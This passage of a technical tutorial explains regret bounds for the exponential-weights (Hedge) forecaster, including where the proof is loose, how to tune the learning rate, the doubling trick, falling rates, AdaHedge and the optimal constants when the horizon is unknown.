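The total weight fell from 3 to 0.940, and ln(0.940/3) = −1.16. The best expert lost 0.84, so the lower bound on this logarithm is −0.84 − ln 3 = −1.94. The chain of inequalities is then −1.94 ≤ −1.16 ≤ −0.49, which gives a regret bound of ln 3 + 4/8 = 1.60. The actual regret was 0.154, about a tenth of the bound.

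The upper limit on the change in the log of the total weight is particularly weak in rounds where the forecaster does well. With η = 1, the limit is above zero whenever the forecaster loses less than 0.125, which is useless because the total weight can't rise.

### Why cruder inequalities give ηT/2

A proof can avoid Hoeffding's lemma by using two inequalities from a first calculus course, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 and ln(1 + u) ≤ u. Together they give

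ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −η E[X] + (η²/2) E[X²].

Since X is at most 1, E[X²] is too, so the error term is at most η²/2 per round instead of η²/8. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives a regret bound of (ln k)/η + ηT/2. With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and η = 0.1, this bound is 73.0 instead of 35.5. Even with the best η for each formula, the cruder bound is twice as large.

The factor of four comes from measuring the spread of the losses around zero, with E[X²], instead of around their mean, with the variance. If every expert loses exactly 1 in some round, then E[X²] = 1 but the variance is 0. All the weights shrink by the same factor, and the approximation ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≈ −ηE[X] is exact, so no allowance for error is needed.

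Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also get ηT/2 with a different proof. They first prove a theorem for their family of regret-based weights by expanding a potential in the regrets to second order. For the exponential rule, the second-order term in each round is at most η/2 times the largest squared difference between the forecaster's loss and an expert's loss. The differences lie between −1 and 1, so this square can be as large as 1. The direct proof through W(t) works only for exponential weights, but it replaces the square with a variance.

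The elementary inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds for every x ≥ 0, so it is still useful when losses are nonnegative but have no upper limit. Forecasters who see only the result of their own choice need this because they have to estimate the other losses, typically by dividing what they observe by the probability of observing it, and a small probability can make the estimate very large. Nikolaou and Terzi (2026), in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback*, study a learner who picks a set of items each round and observes only the value of the whole set. They subtract 1 from each observed reward, which lies in [0,1], so that every estimated reward is zero or negative, and their analysis of exponential weights relies on that sign.

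A third inequality at the same step is better than Hoeffding's lemma when the best expert is very good. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the curve exp(−ηx) lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so

E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η)) E[X].

Applying ln(1 + u) ≤ u and then Jensen's inequality, and summing as before, gives

L(T) ≤ (ηL* + ln k) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Littlestone and Warmuth obtained this bound for averaged forecasts under absolute loss, with β = e^(−η). If one of ten experts is perfect and η = 1, it limits the forecaster's total loss to 3.64 for any number of rounds, whereas the bound with ηT/8 reaches 127.3 after 1,000 rounds. But in the three-expert example, where the best expert lost 0.84 in four rounds, the bound with ηT/8 is tighter, at 0.84 + 1.60 = 2.44 compared with 3.07.

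### Where the proof is loose

The proof uses three inequalities, and each can give away something. To see how much, it helps to express the change in ln W as a loss. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, define the mix loss of round t as −(1/η) ln(W(t)/W(t−1)). Let M be its total over all rounds and H the total loss of Hedge, which is the sum of the experts' average losses. Then

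L(T) − L* = (M − L*) + (H − M) + (L(T) − H).

De Rooij and colleagues use the first two brackets to split Hedge's own regret. The last bracket appears because the forecaster averages forecasts instead of losses. The three brackets are at most (ln k)/η, ηT/8 and 0, respectively. In the example with three experts and η = 1, M is 1.160 and H is 1.299. The brackets compare with their bounds as follows.

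| Inequality | Quantity | Actual value | Limit in the proof | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight ≥ best expert's weight | M − L* | 0.320 | 1.099 | 0.779 |
| Hoeffding's lemma | H − M | 0.139 | 0.500 | 0.361 |
| Jensen's inequality | L(T) − H | −0.305 | 0 | 0.305 |
| All three | Regret | 0.154 | 1.599 | 1.445 |

Replacing the total weight by the best expert's weight introduces a slack of (1/η) ln(1/r), where r is the best expert's share of the weight after the last round. In the example, r is 45.9%, so the slack is 0.779. The slack is zero only if k = 1, because all weights are positive, but it is close to zero whenever the best expert ends with nearly all the weight. If all k experts finish with the same cumulative loss, r is 1/k and the slack is the whole (ln k)/η term.

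An exercise in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book recovers some of this loss when several experts do well. Suppose n of the experts finish with a loss of at most L. Their combined weight is at least n exp(−ηL), and using it in place of a single weight gives

L(T) ≤ L + (1/η) ln(k/n) + ηT/8.

If 100 of 1,000 experts are good in this sense, the ln k term in the bound falls from ln 1,000 = 6.91 to ln 10 = 2.30. Adding copies of any expert therefore changes the bound only by changing the proportion of good experts.

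The forecaster can also start with unequal weights if there is reason to trust some experts more. For regret against expert i, the same proof holds with ln(W(0)/w(i,0)) in place of ln k. With ten experts, giving one of them half of the initial weight and splitting the rest equally reduces this logarithm from 2.30 to 0.69 for that expert and raises it to 2.89 for the other nine. A mistaken preference raises the bound only slightly because the initial weights enter it through a logarithm.

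**Hoeffding's lemma.** De Rooij and colleagues use the term "mixability gap" for the difference between Hedge's loss and the mix loss in one round. *Adaptive Hedge* (van Erven, Koolen and colleagues, 2011) points out that this gap always lies between 0 and η/8. It is zero if all the experts have the same loss in that round.

The gap never reaches its upper limit η/8. The proof replaces the variance by 1/4 everywhere between s = 0 and s = −η, but a variable in [0,1] has variance 1/4 only if it equals 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Tilting changes these probabilities as s varies, so the variance cannot stay at 1/4. For small η the difference is negligible. If half the weight is on experts who lose 0 and half on experts who lose 1, the gap is 0.1201 for η = 1, against a limit of 0.125, and 0.012495 for η = 0.1, against a limit of 0.0125.

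If the weight divides unevenly between losses of 0 and 1, the constant 1/8 is too large at every η. Kearns and Saul found the best constant for this case in 1998, a result that *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) extends. If m is the share of the weight on experts who lose 1, the constant is

(1 − 2m) / (4 ln((1 − m)/m)),

which tends to 1/8 as m tends to 1/2. It is 0.091 for m = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.053 for m = 0.01 or 0.99. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) locates the value of s at which the constant is exact, 2 ln((1 − m)/m). For m = 0.9 this means η = 4.39, and the update then swaps the two shares, leaving 10% of the weight on the experts who were wrong. For m below 1/2 the value is positive, so a forecaster, whose s is always negative, never meets the worst case and the gap is smaller still, at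 most (η/2) m(1 − m). These constants apply to losses strictly between 0 and 1 as well, with m as the experts' average loss, because the chord inequality above shows that for a given average, losses of 0 and 1 make E[exp(−ηX)] largest.

Another refinement keeps the variance v of the experts' losses under the current shares instead of replacing it by 1/4. Using an inequality due to Bernstein, de Rooij and colleagues bound the mixability gap by v × (e^η − η − 1)/η, which is close to ηv/2 for small η. In round 4 of the example, v is 0.056 and this bound is 0.040. The actual gap is 0.026, and Hoeffding's lemma gives a bound of 0.125. But when v is 1/4 and η = 1, the variance bound is 0.180, so Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter bound in the hardest rounds.

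The gap also shrinks when one expert holds most of the weight. Van Erven and colleagues show that, for η up to 1, it is at most 0.718 × η × (1 − r), where r is now the largest share of the weight at the start of the round. If the four days of the example repeat, the "0.9" expert has 99% of the weight after 29 repetitions. From then on the gap is at most 0.0072 per round, while the proof still adds 0.125. So on easy sequences the term ηT/8 keeps growing long after the gap has become close to zero.

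**Jensen's inequality** holds with equality if all the experts make the same forecast or if the loss is linear in p over the range of the forecasts. The absolute loss |p − y| is linear in p when outcomes are only 0 or 1, since it equals p when y = 0 and 1 − p when y = 1. Under squared loss, the two sides differ by the variance of the forecasts, so the inequality is strict whenever the experts disagree.

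Jensen's inequality is also the only step that can make regret negative. M is never less than L*, because the average of the k final weights cannot exceed the largest of them, and H is never less than M, because the mixability gap is never negative. Hedge's loss is therefore at least the best expert's, and so is the forecaster's under absolute loss with yes/no outcomes. Under squared loss the forecaster can beat every expert, as in the example with two constant experts and a forecaster who always says 0.5. Hoeffding's lemma and Jensen's inequality cannot both be tight for squared loss. When experts with losses of 0 and 1 each hold half the weight, the mixability gap is close to η/8, but the average forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25 instead of Hedge's 0.5. This reduction exceeds η/8 for any η below 2, which makes a much smaller regret possible.

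## Which learning rate gives the square-root bound?

The bound (ln k)/η + ηT/8 holds for every learning rate η, so a forecaster who knows the horizon T before the first round can choose the η that minimizes it.

### Minimising the bound

The derivative of the bound with respect to η is −(ln k)/η² + T/8, which is zero when η² = 8 ln k / T. The second derivative, 2(ln k)/η³, is positive, so this point is the minimum. The best rate is

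η = √(8 ln k / T).

At this rate (ln k)/η and ηT/8 both equal √((T/8) ln k), and adding them gives

L(T) − L* ≤ 2√((T/8) ln k) = √((T/2) ln k).

The product of the two terms is (T/8) ln k for every η. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best η makes the two terms equal. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) uses the same fact to tune the Weighted Majority Algorithm.

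### Committing too slowly and reacting too strongly

Suppose one of k experts has a cumulative loss at least (ln k)/η lower than every other expert's. Its weight is then at least k times each of the others, so it holds more than half of the total. An expert therefore needs a lead of roughly (ln k)/η before the forecaster mostly follows it. With ten experts, this lead is 230 at η = 0.01 and 2.3 at η = 1. A small η leaves substantial weight on bad experts for a long time, while a large η makes the forecaster follow leads that may not last.

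Two loss sequences, each with two experts and 1,000 rounds, distinguish these sources of regret. In the alternating sequence, which de Rooij and colleagues use as the worst case for copying the leader, one expert loses 0.5 in round 1 and the other loses 0. After that, the current leader always loses 1 and the other expert loses 0, so the lead changes every round. In the one-sided sequence, one expert always loses 0 and the other always loses 1. The table lists the regret of Hedge, whose loss in each round is the weighted average of the experts' losses.

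| Learning rate | Regret, alternating | Regret, one-sided | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| 0.0745 (tuned) | 9.5 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 122.6 | 1.0 | 125.7 |
| Copying the leader | 499.8 | 0.5 | none |

On the alternating sequence, Hedge puts slightly more than half of its weight on the expert about to lose, and its regret grows by almost exactly η/8 per round. On the one-sided sequence, its regret is close to (ln 2)/η. The regret on each sequence is therefore close to one of the bound's two terms. The tuned rate makes these terms equal, so its regret is about half the bound on both sequences.

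The tuned rate depends only on T and k. It gives the best guarantee, but other rates can have lower regret on particular data. De Rooij and colleagues also tried a sequence almost the same as the alternating one, but in which one expert takes the lead in round 1 and never loses it. Copying the leader then has a regret of only 0.5, and the worst learning rates are those near 1. In another experiment, one expert pulls ahead slowly, with a total loss of 492 over 1,000 rounds against the other's 508. Both η = 1 and copying the leader do much better than the tuned rate in that experiment.

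### The size of the bound

The table gives the tuned rate for ten experts, and the bound for ten and for a thousand.

| Rounds | η, k = 10 | Bound, k = 10 | Per round | Bound, k = 1,000 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 10.7 | 0.107 | 18.6 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.136 | 33.9 | 0.034 | 58.8 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 107.3 | 0.011 | 185.8 | 0.019 |

Running the forecaster for 100 times as many rounds multiplies the regret bound by 10 and divides the bound per round by 10. Increasing the number of experts from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the regret bound by only √3 ≈ 1.73, because ln 1,000 is three times ln 10. With a million experts, the bound is about 2.45 times as large as with 10.

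Other weighting rules can be much more sensitive to k. For the polynomial rule that weights experts by the forecaster's regret towards them, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound of √(Tk). Over 1,000 rounds, this bound is 100 for ten experts and 1,000 for a thousand experts. The second bound is useless because no forecaster can lose more than 1,000 in that time. An advantage of the rule is that it has no learning rate to tune.

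To guarantee an average regret of at most ε per round, the forecaster needs T ≥ (ln k)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.01 this means about 11,500 rounds with ten experts and 34,500 with a thousand, and halving ε quadruples both numbers.

The square-root bound is weak over short horizons. A forecaster who ignores the experts and always predicts 0.5 loses at most 0.25 per round under squared loss, so its regret is at most T/4. The square-root bound is smaller than T/4 only when T exceeds 8 ln k, which takes 19 rounds with ten experts and 56 with a thousand. The tuned rate is 1 at T = 8 ln k, so a tuned rate above 1 is a sign that the horizon is too short for the bound to be much use.

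### The cost of a wrong rate

Suppose the forecaster uses c times the tuned rate. This divides the term (ln k)/η by c and multiplies ηT/8 by c. Since the two terms were equal, the bound becomes

(c + 1/c)/2 × √((T/2) ln k).

| Rate is too high or too low by a factor of | Increase in the bound |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 113% |
| 10 | 405% |

Small errors in η barely increase the bound because it is flat near its minimum. Errors in T matter even less because the tuned rate depends on the square root of T. If a forecaster expects 1,000 rounds and gets 4,000, or 250, η is off by a factor of 2 and the bound is 25% larger than with the correct T.

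A large error in the learning rate makes the bound much worse. With ten experts, a rate tuned for 100 rounds but kept for 10,000 gives a bound of 542 instead of 107. Nearly all of the 542 comes from the term ηT/8, which grows in proportion to T if η stays fixed. If T is unknown in advance, the forecaster therefore has to change η over time.

### Losses with a different range

For losses in [0, B], the second term of the bound becomes ηB²T/8, and the same calculation gives

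η = (1/B) √(8 ln k / T) and L(T) − L* ≤ B √((T/2) ln k).

If losses lie in [0, B], dividing the usual learning rate by B is equivalent to dividing every loss by B, running the forecaster with the usual rate, and multiplying the regret by B. The summed Brier score has B = 2, so ten experts over 1,000 rounds need η = 0.068, and the bound is 67.9. Forgetting to halve the rate raises the bound by 25%.

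With squared loss, B is the square of the largest possible error. If temperatures and forecasts all lie within a 20-degree range, B is 400. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 13,600, or 13.6 squared degrees per round, and η is 0.00034. A rate copied from a problem with losses in [0,1] would make the forecaster put almost all its weight on the expert with the lowest total loss so far.

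B can be the largest gap between the best and worst experts' losses in any one round, because Hoeffding's lemma depends only on the width of the interval containing the losses. For yes/no events and experts who always forecast between 0.3 and 0.7, every squared loss lies between 0.09 and 0.49. The width is 0.4, so the tuned rate is 2.5 times as high and the bound falls from 33.9 to 13.6. Setting this rate requires knowing the width in advance.

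### Unequal starting weights

For an expert that starts with a share q of the total weight, ln(1/q) replaces ln k in the bound, so tuning η for that expert gives a regret bound of √((T/2) ln(1/q)).

The forecaster has only one η, but the best rate for each expert depends on that expert's share of the weight. In the earlier example, one of ten experts, the favourite, gets half of the weight. Let T be 1,000.

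| Starting weights | η | Bound against the favourite | Bound against any other expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.136 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Half on the favourite | 0.074 (tuned for the favourite) | 18.6 | 48.1 |
| Half on the favourite | 0.136 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| Half on the favourite | 0.152 (tuned for the others) | 23.6 | 38.0 |

Keeping the learning rate tuned for equal weights is a sensible compromise here. It lowers the bound against the favoured expert by about a third and raises the bounds against the others by 13%.

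Unequal weights also allow an infinite list of experts, as long as the shares add up to 1. If expert i gets share 1/(i(i + 1)), then ln(1/q) is 4.7 for the tenth expert and 13.8 for the thousandth, about twice what equal weights over the first i experts would give. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat infinite lists for a narrower class of losses, but the step that introduces q is the same.

The same logarithm appears when the comparison is with a group of experts instead of one. Nikolaou and Terzi spread weight over n items and compare the learner with an even split over the best fixed set of m items, and their bound contains ln(n/m) in place of ln n. In the earlier example with 100 good experts among 1,000, the tuned bound over 1,000 rounds is 33.9, the same as for ten experts. If the number of good experts is unknown and the learning rate is tuned for ln 1,000, the rate is √3 times too high and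 the bound is 39.2, still well below the 58.8 for a single good expert.

### Why textbooks give different constants

Many books and lecture notes state the bound as √(2T ln k) because their proofs allow an error of η/2 per round instead of the tighter η/8. Seldin does this and leaves the improvement, which uses Hoeffding's lemma, as an exercise. Hazan uses the still looser inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x², which raises the error per round to η and the tuned bound to 2√(T ln k).

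Each analysis also has its own recommended learning rate. The last column of the table gives the regret bound at that rate from the sharper formula, (ln k)/η + ηT/8, for ten experts, 1,000 rounds and losses in [0,1].

| Allowance per round | Recommended rate | Stated bound | Value | Sharper bound at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η/8 | √(8 ln k / T) = 0.136 | √((T/2) ln k) | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| η/2 | √(2 ln k / T) = 0.068 | √(2T ln k) | 67.9 | 42.4 |
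| η | √(ln k / T) = 0.048 | 2√(T ln k) | 96.0 | 54.0 |

So a forecaster who sets the learning rate from a looser analysis has a better guarantee than that analysis states. It is still not the best one, because overestimating the error makes the learning rate too low. De Rooij and colleagues noticed this effect in a method by Hazan and Kale, whose learning rate comes from a bound with a large constant. The method did best of all on the alternating sequence, where a low learning rate helps, and worse in later experiments.

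The bound √(2T ln k) can also be sharp for losses with a wider range. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi obtain it for a forecaster that replaces each expert's loss with a linear approximation taking values in [−1, 1]. This interval has width 2, so Hoeffding's lemma gives 2√((T/2) ln k) = √(2T ln k).

Rakhlin's *Online Methods in Machine Learning* has the largest constant of all, with a bound of √(8 ln k / T) per round, or √(8T ln k) in total. The forecasts lie in [−1, 1] and the outcomes are −1 or 1, so the absolute loss runs from 0 to 2. Rakhlin also derives √((ln k)/(2T)) per round for losses of 0 or 1, and attributes the fourfold difference in constants to the scale of the loss. But the scale accounts for only a factor of 2. The other factor of 2 arises because his proof treats a variable confined to an interval of width 2 as if it could lie anywhere in [−2, 2]. Hoeffding's lemma with the correct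 width would give √(2T ln k) for his losses too.

Some bounds contain the best expert's loss L* in place of T. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi tune the bound (ηL* + ln k)/(1 − e^(−η)) by setting η = ln(1 + √(2 ln k / L*)), and obtain a regret of at most √(2L* ln k) + ln k. If the best of ten experts has a total loss of 20 over 1,000 rounds, this rate is 0.39 and the regret bound is 11.9, compared with 33.9 for the rate based on T. Once L* reaches T/4, this bound is no longer smaller, because √(2L* ln k) is then at least √((T/2) ln k) and the bound adds ln k to it. This tuning requires the forecaster to know L* before the first round, and L* is usually harder to guess than T.

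## What if the number of rounds is not known in advance?

The forecaster must know T to use the tuned rate √(8 ln k / T), but a weather service has no final round. It needs an anytime bound, which holds at every T without the forecaster knowing T in advance. No fixed rate works for every T, so the forecaster can either restart from time to time with a lower rate or lower the rate a little in every round.

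### Restarting on longer and longer blocks

The doubling trick divides the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of each block, the forecaster resets every weight to 1 and switches to the learning rate tuned for that block's length.

Number the blocks m = 0, 1, 2, …, so that block m has 2^m rounds. The regret within block m is at most √(2^m) × √((ln k)/2). In each block, the expert who is best overall loses at least as much as that block's own best expert, so the regret over all T rounds is at most the sum of the block regrets. If round T falls in block M, this sum contains

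1 + √2 + (√2)² + … + (√2)^M = ((√2)^(M+1) − 1)/(√2 − 1).

The blocks before block M contain 2^M − 1 rounds, so T is at least 2^M and (√2)^(M+1) is at most √2 × √T. Hence

L(T) − L* ≤ √2/(√2 − 1) × √((T/2) ln k).

The factor √2/(√2 − 1) equals 2 + √2, or about 3.41. It is slightly larger than necessary because it includes the whole bound for the last block, even if that block has only just begun. If the last block's bound counts only the rounds played so far, the factor lies between 2.41 and 2.91 over long horizons.

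The trick works for any method with a √T bound. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) applies it, with the same factor, to forecasters who see only the result of their own choice. But the trick is wasteful, because at round 512 the forecaster discards the evidence from the first 511 rounds and returns to equal weights. Seldin calls a more careful analysis "much more elegant".

### A rate that falls in every round

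The alternative is to use the rate

η(t) = √(4 ln k / t)

in round t, and the weights w(i,t−1) = exp(−η(t) L(i,t−1)). With ten experts, the rate is 0.30 in round 100 and 0.03 in round 10,000. It is above the known-T rate for the first half of the rounds and below it for the second half.

The current rate multiplies the whole cumulative loss, so the forecaster has to recompute the weights from the totals in each round. If it instead kept the old update and multiplied each weight by exp(−η(t) × loss), a loss in round 1 would permanently count ten times as much as an equal loss in round 100. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* warns that this prevents control of the regret at every T.

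With the correct weights, a fixed lead in cumulative loss has less influence as the rounds go on. A lead of 5 gives an expert 4.6 times a rival's weight in round 100, but only 1.16 times in round 10,000. To keep the same relative weight, the lead must grow in proportion to √t.

In a short note on the textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a bound for any rates that never increase. If the loss is convex and lies in [0,1], then at every T

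L(T) − L* ≤ (ln k)/η(T) + (1/8)(η(1) + … + η(T)).

If all the rates are equal, this is the earlier bound for a fixed η. For η(t) = √(4 ln k / t), the first term is ½√(T ln k). The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, so the second term is also at most ½√(T ln k). Together they give

L(T) − L* ≤ √(T ln k) at every T.

This is √2 times the bound for a known T.

### The proof by induction

The earlier proof followed the total weight, but with a changing rate the total weight also moves when the rate does. Chernov instead follows a score for each expert,

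s(i,t) = exp( η(t) × [L(t) − L(i,t) − (η(1) + … + η(t))/8] ).

Expert i's score is large if the forecaster has much more regret towards expert i than the allowance of η/8 per round. We claim that the average of the k scores never exceeds 1. This holds at the start, when there are no losses and every score is 1.

Suppose the claim holds after round t − 1. The forecaster first changes the rate from η(t−1) to η(t), which raises each score to the power a = η(t)/η(t−1). The proof requires a rate that never increases, so a is at most 1 and the function x^a is concave. Jensen's inequality then shows that the average of the new scores is at most the old average raised to the power a, which is still at most 1.

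The adjusted scores s(i,t−1)^a are the forecaster's weights in round t, up to a factor common to all experts. The adjusted scores sum to at most k, so expert i's share of the weight, q(i), is at least s(i,t−1)^a / k.

Now the outcome appears. Let x(i) be expert i's loss and ℓ the forecaster's loss in this round. Hoeffding's lemma and convexity, used as before, give

sum over i of q(i) × exp( η(t)(ℓ − x(i)) − η(t)²/8 ) ≤ 1.

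Replacing q(i) with the smaller number s(i,t−1)^a / k keeps the sum at most 1. Since s(i,t−1)^a times that exponential equals s(i,t), the average score after round t is at most 1.

After the last round, the scores are positive and average at most 1, so no single score can exceed k. Taking the logarithm of s(i,T) ≤ k for the best expert and dividing by η(T) gives the bound.

The argument first appeared in a more general form in Chernov and Zhdanov's *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (2014, first presented in 2010), which gives older losses less weight. If every loss is multiplied by α in each later round, the regret in discounted losses stays below √((ln k)/(1 − α)). With ten experts and α = 0.99, this bound is 15.2, while the largest possible discounted loss is 100.

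### The older constant

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi had earlier used the rate √(8 ln k / t), which is the known-T formula with t in place of T, and proved a regret of at most 2√((T/2) ln k) + √((ln k)/8). Their proof tracks the current leader's share of the weight. A change of rate enters the proof twice, through the leader's share and through the total weight under the old and new rates, and each time it can add (1/η(t+1) − 1/η(t)) ln k to the bound. Their bound therefore contains (2/η(T) − 1/η(1)) ln k where Chernov's contains (ln k)/η(T).

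The improvement comes almost entirely from the proof, since putting the older rate into Chernov's formula gives a bound of 1.06√(T ln k). The table lists the bounds for ten experts.

| Rounds | T known | Falling rate, Chernov | Falling rate, older proof | Doubling trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 33.9 | 48.0 | 68.4 | 115.8 |
| 10,000 | 107.3 | 151.7 | 215.1 | 366.3 |

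### When the best expert is good

The bound √(2L* ln k) + ln k, for a forecaster who tunes η to the best expert's loss L*, does not contain T. The derivation starts from the bound L(T) ≤ (ηL* + ln k)/(1 − e^(−η)) and applies the inequality η ≤ (e^η − e^(−η))/2 in the numerator, so the term with L* becomes L*(e^η + 1)/2. Setting e^η = 1 + √(2 ln k / L*) turns this term into L* + √(L* ln k / 2) and the other into ln k + √(L* ln k / 2).

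A good best expert helps because the experts' losses can't vary much in a round where their weighted average is small. If that average is m, their variance is at most m(1 − m), and the error in that round is at most about ηm/2 instead of η/8. A forecaster that stays close to an expert who rarely errs has a small m in most rounds, so the errors add up to roughly ηL*/2 instead of ηT/8. Balancing ηL*/2 against (ln k)/η gives the leading term √(2L* ln k). If the best expert has zero loss, the regret is at most ln k, or 2.3 with ten experts, for any number of rounds.

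L* is known only at the end, but the forecaster can base the rate on the smallest cumulative loss of any option so far. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report that this gives a regret of at most 2√(2L* ln k) plus a constant times ln k. The leading term is again twice the one for a rate tuned in advance. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor for several decision sets, including the set of all ways to divide weight among k options. A better method might therefore improve the constant but not the form of the bound. The upper bound doesn't require knowing the number of rounds or L* in advance.

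### AdaHedge and second-order bounds

The falling rate is chosen in advance for the worst case, with an allowance of η/8 in every round. AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues developed, uses the error that has actually occurred. After each round, the forecaster can compute the mixability gap, the difference between Hedge's loss and the mix loss. Let G(t) be the sum of these gaps over the first t rounds. AdaHedge sets

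η(t) = (ln k) / G(t−1).

The best fixed η makes (ln k)/η equal to ηT/8, the bound on the total gap. AdaHedge instead sets η so that (ln k)/η equals G, the total gap so far. At the start G is zero and η is infinite, so the forecaster copies the leader, dividing the weight equally in a tie. The gap in each round is never negative, so η never rises.

The regret is at most 2G(T). It equals the total gap G(T) plus the excess of the total mix loss over L*. For a fixed sequence of losses, a higher η never increases the total mix loss. The mix loss under falling rates is therefore at most what the final rate would have given from the start, which is at most L* + (ln k)/η(T) = L* + G(T−1). Applying the same fact to the falling rate, with gaps of at most η(t)/8, also proves Chernov's bound in two lines.

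It remains to bound G. Write δ for the gap in round t and v for the variance of the experts' losses under the current weights. In round t, G² increases by 2δG(t−1) + δ², and G(t−1) = (ln k)/η(t) by the choice of rate. De Rooij and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality to show that δ/η(t) ≤ v/2 + δ/3. If V is the sum of the variances over all rounds, adding up the increases gives G(T)² ≤ V ln k + (1 + (2/3) ln k) G(T). Solving for G(T) and doubling it, they obtain

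regret ≤ 2√(V ln k) + (4/3) ln k + 2.

This is a second-order bound, meaning it depends on squared deviations of the losses. Bounds in terms of L* are called first-order. The two can differ greatly. If every expert loses 0.4 in every round, L* grows in proportion to T while V stays at zero. V also stops growing when nearly all the weight settles on one expert, whatever that expert's loss is.

The variance in a round is at most 1/4, so V is at most T/4 and the leading term of AdaHedge's bound is at most √(T ln k), the same as for the falling rate. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, AdaHedge's worst-case bound is 53.1, compared with 48.0 for the falling rate.

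V depends on the forecaster's own weights, so nobody can compute it from the data alone. De Rooij and colleagues therefore derive a second bound,

2√(L*(T − L*)/T × ln k) + (16/3) ln k + 2.

If the best of ten experts has a total loss L* of 20 over 1,000 rounds, the AdaHedge bound is 27.7. A forecaster who knew L* in advance would have a bound of 11.9, so the additive terms matter at this scale. The leading term is small when L* is close to zero or to T, which is useful when an application records gains instead of losses. AdaHedge also does not require the range of the losses in advance, but the tuned rate does.

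A weakness of AdaHedge is that a few difficult early rounds raise G and lower the rate, which makes the weights more equal. More equal weights can produce larger gaps later, which lower the rate further. De Rooij and colleagues show this on a sequence in which one expert takes the lead in round 1 and never loses it. AdaHedge's regret there is close to its worst-case bound, while copying the leader has almost no regret. Their remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between copying the leader and AdaHedge, and switches when the gap accumulated under one becomes too large relative to the gap accumulated under the other. Its regret is within a constant factor of both the regret of copying the leader and AdaHedge's bound.

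NormalHedge, a different weighting rule, has no learning rate to tune. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) uses it to choose among small language models that draft text for a larger one, and in its experiments regret soon stops growing. The guarantee known at the time did not explain this, although Freund had conjectured a stronger one in 2016. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) gives a bound of that kind.

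### Data with one clearly best expert

Suppose that the losses in each round are an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and that the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least d. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, prove that Hedge with the falling rate then has, for three or more experts and at every T,

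expected regret ≤ (4 ln k + 25)/d,

where the comparison is with the expert whose expected loss is lowest. The bound does not grow with T, even though the rate does not depend on the data. They also show that no method can do better than (ln k)/(256d) on all such distributions, so the dependence on k and d is right, though the constants are far apart. With ten experts and d = 0.1, the upper bound is 342, which is smaller than √(T ln k) only after about 51,000 rounds.

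The proof splits time at about (ln k)/d² rounds. Before then, random variation can hide the best expert, but the worst-case bound √(t ln k) limits the regret to the order of (ln k)/d. Afterwards, the best expert very probably leads every other by at least dt/2, so the others' combined weight relative to the leader's is at most k × exp(−η(t)dt/2). Since η(t) is proportional to 1/√t, the exponent grows in magnitude like √t, and these weights have a finite sum over all later rounds. With a rate of this size, the weights concentrate on the best expert at about the time its lead becomes reliable, whatever the value of d.

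With the tuned fixed η, by contrast, the weights settle only once the best expert leads by about √((T/8) ln k), so a longer horizon means a slower start. The doubling trick has the same problem in every block, and each restart also discards the evidence about which expert was best. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that neither method adapts to this kind of data.

The difference is visible in the simplest case, with two experts, one that always has loss 0 and one that always has loss 1. The table gives Hedge's regret.

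| Rule | After 1,000 rounds | After 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, tuned for T | 9.6 | 93.3 |
| Doubling trick | 24.5 | 261 |
| Falling rate | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| AdaHedge | 0.8 | 0.8 |

On the alternating sequence, where the current leader always loses, the falling rate has a regret of 12.9 after 1,000 rounds and the fixed rate has a regret of 9.5. The falling rate does a little worse on this hard sequence but much better on the easy one, so it is the better default even for a forecaster who knows T.

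Mourtada and Gaïffas extend a similar guarantee to data that are not random, provided that one expert eventually pulls ahead at a steady rate. When two experts' losses rise and fall together, one may beat the other by a tiny but consistent margin d. They find that long-run regret with a falling learning rate still depends only on d, whereas some methods with second-order bounds exploit the consistency.

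### The unavoidable price

Chernov's bound is √2 times the known-T bound. For two experts, some increase is unavoidable, and its smallest possible size is known. If T is known, the smallest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is √(T/(2π)), or 0.399√T, for large T. Luo and Schapire proved in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) that the best anytime guarantee must be strictly worse. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues then found it to be 0.653√t in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020), so not knowing T raises the optimal guarantee by a factor of 1.64. After 1,000 rounds the two optimal values are 12.6 and 20.7, while the falling rate guarantees 26.3.

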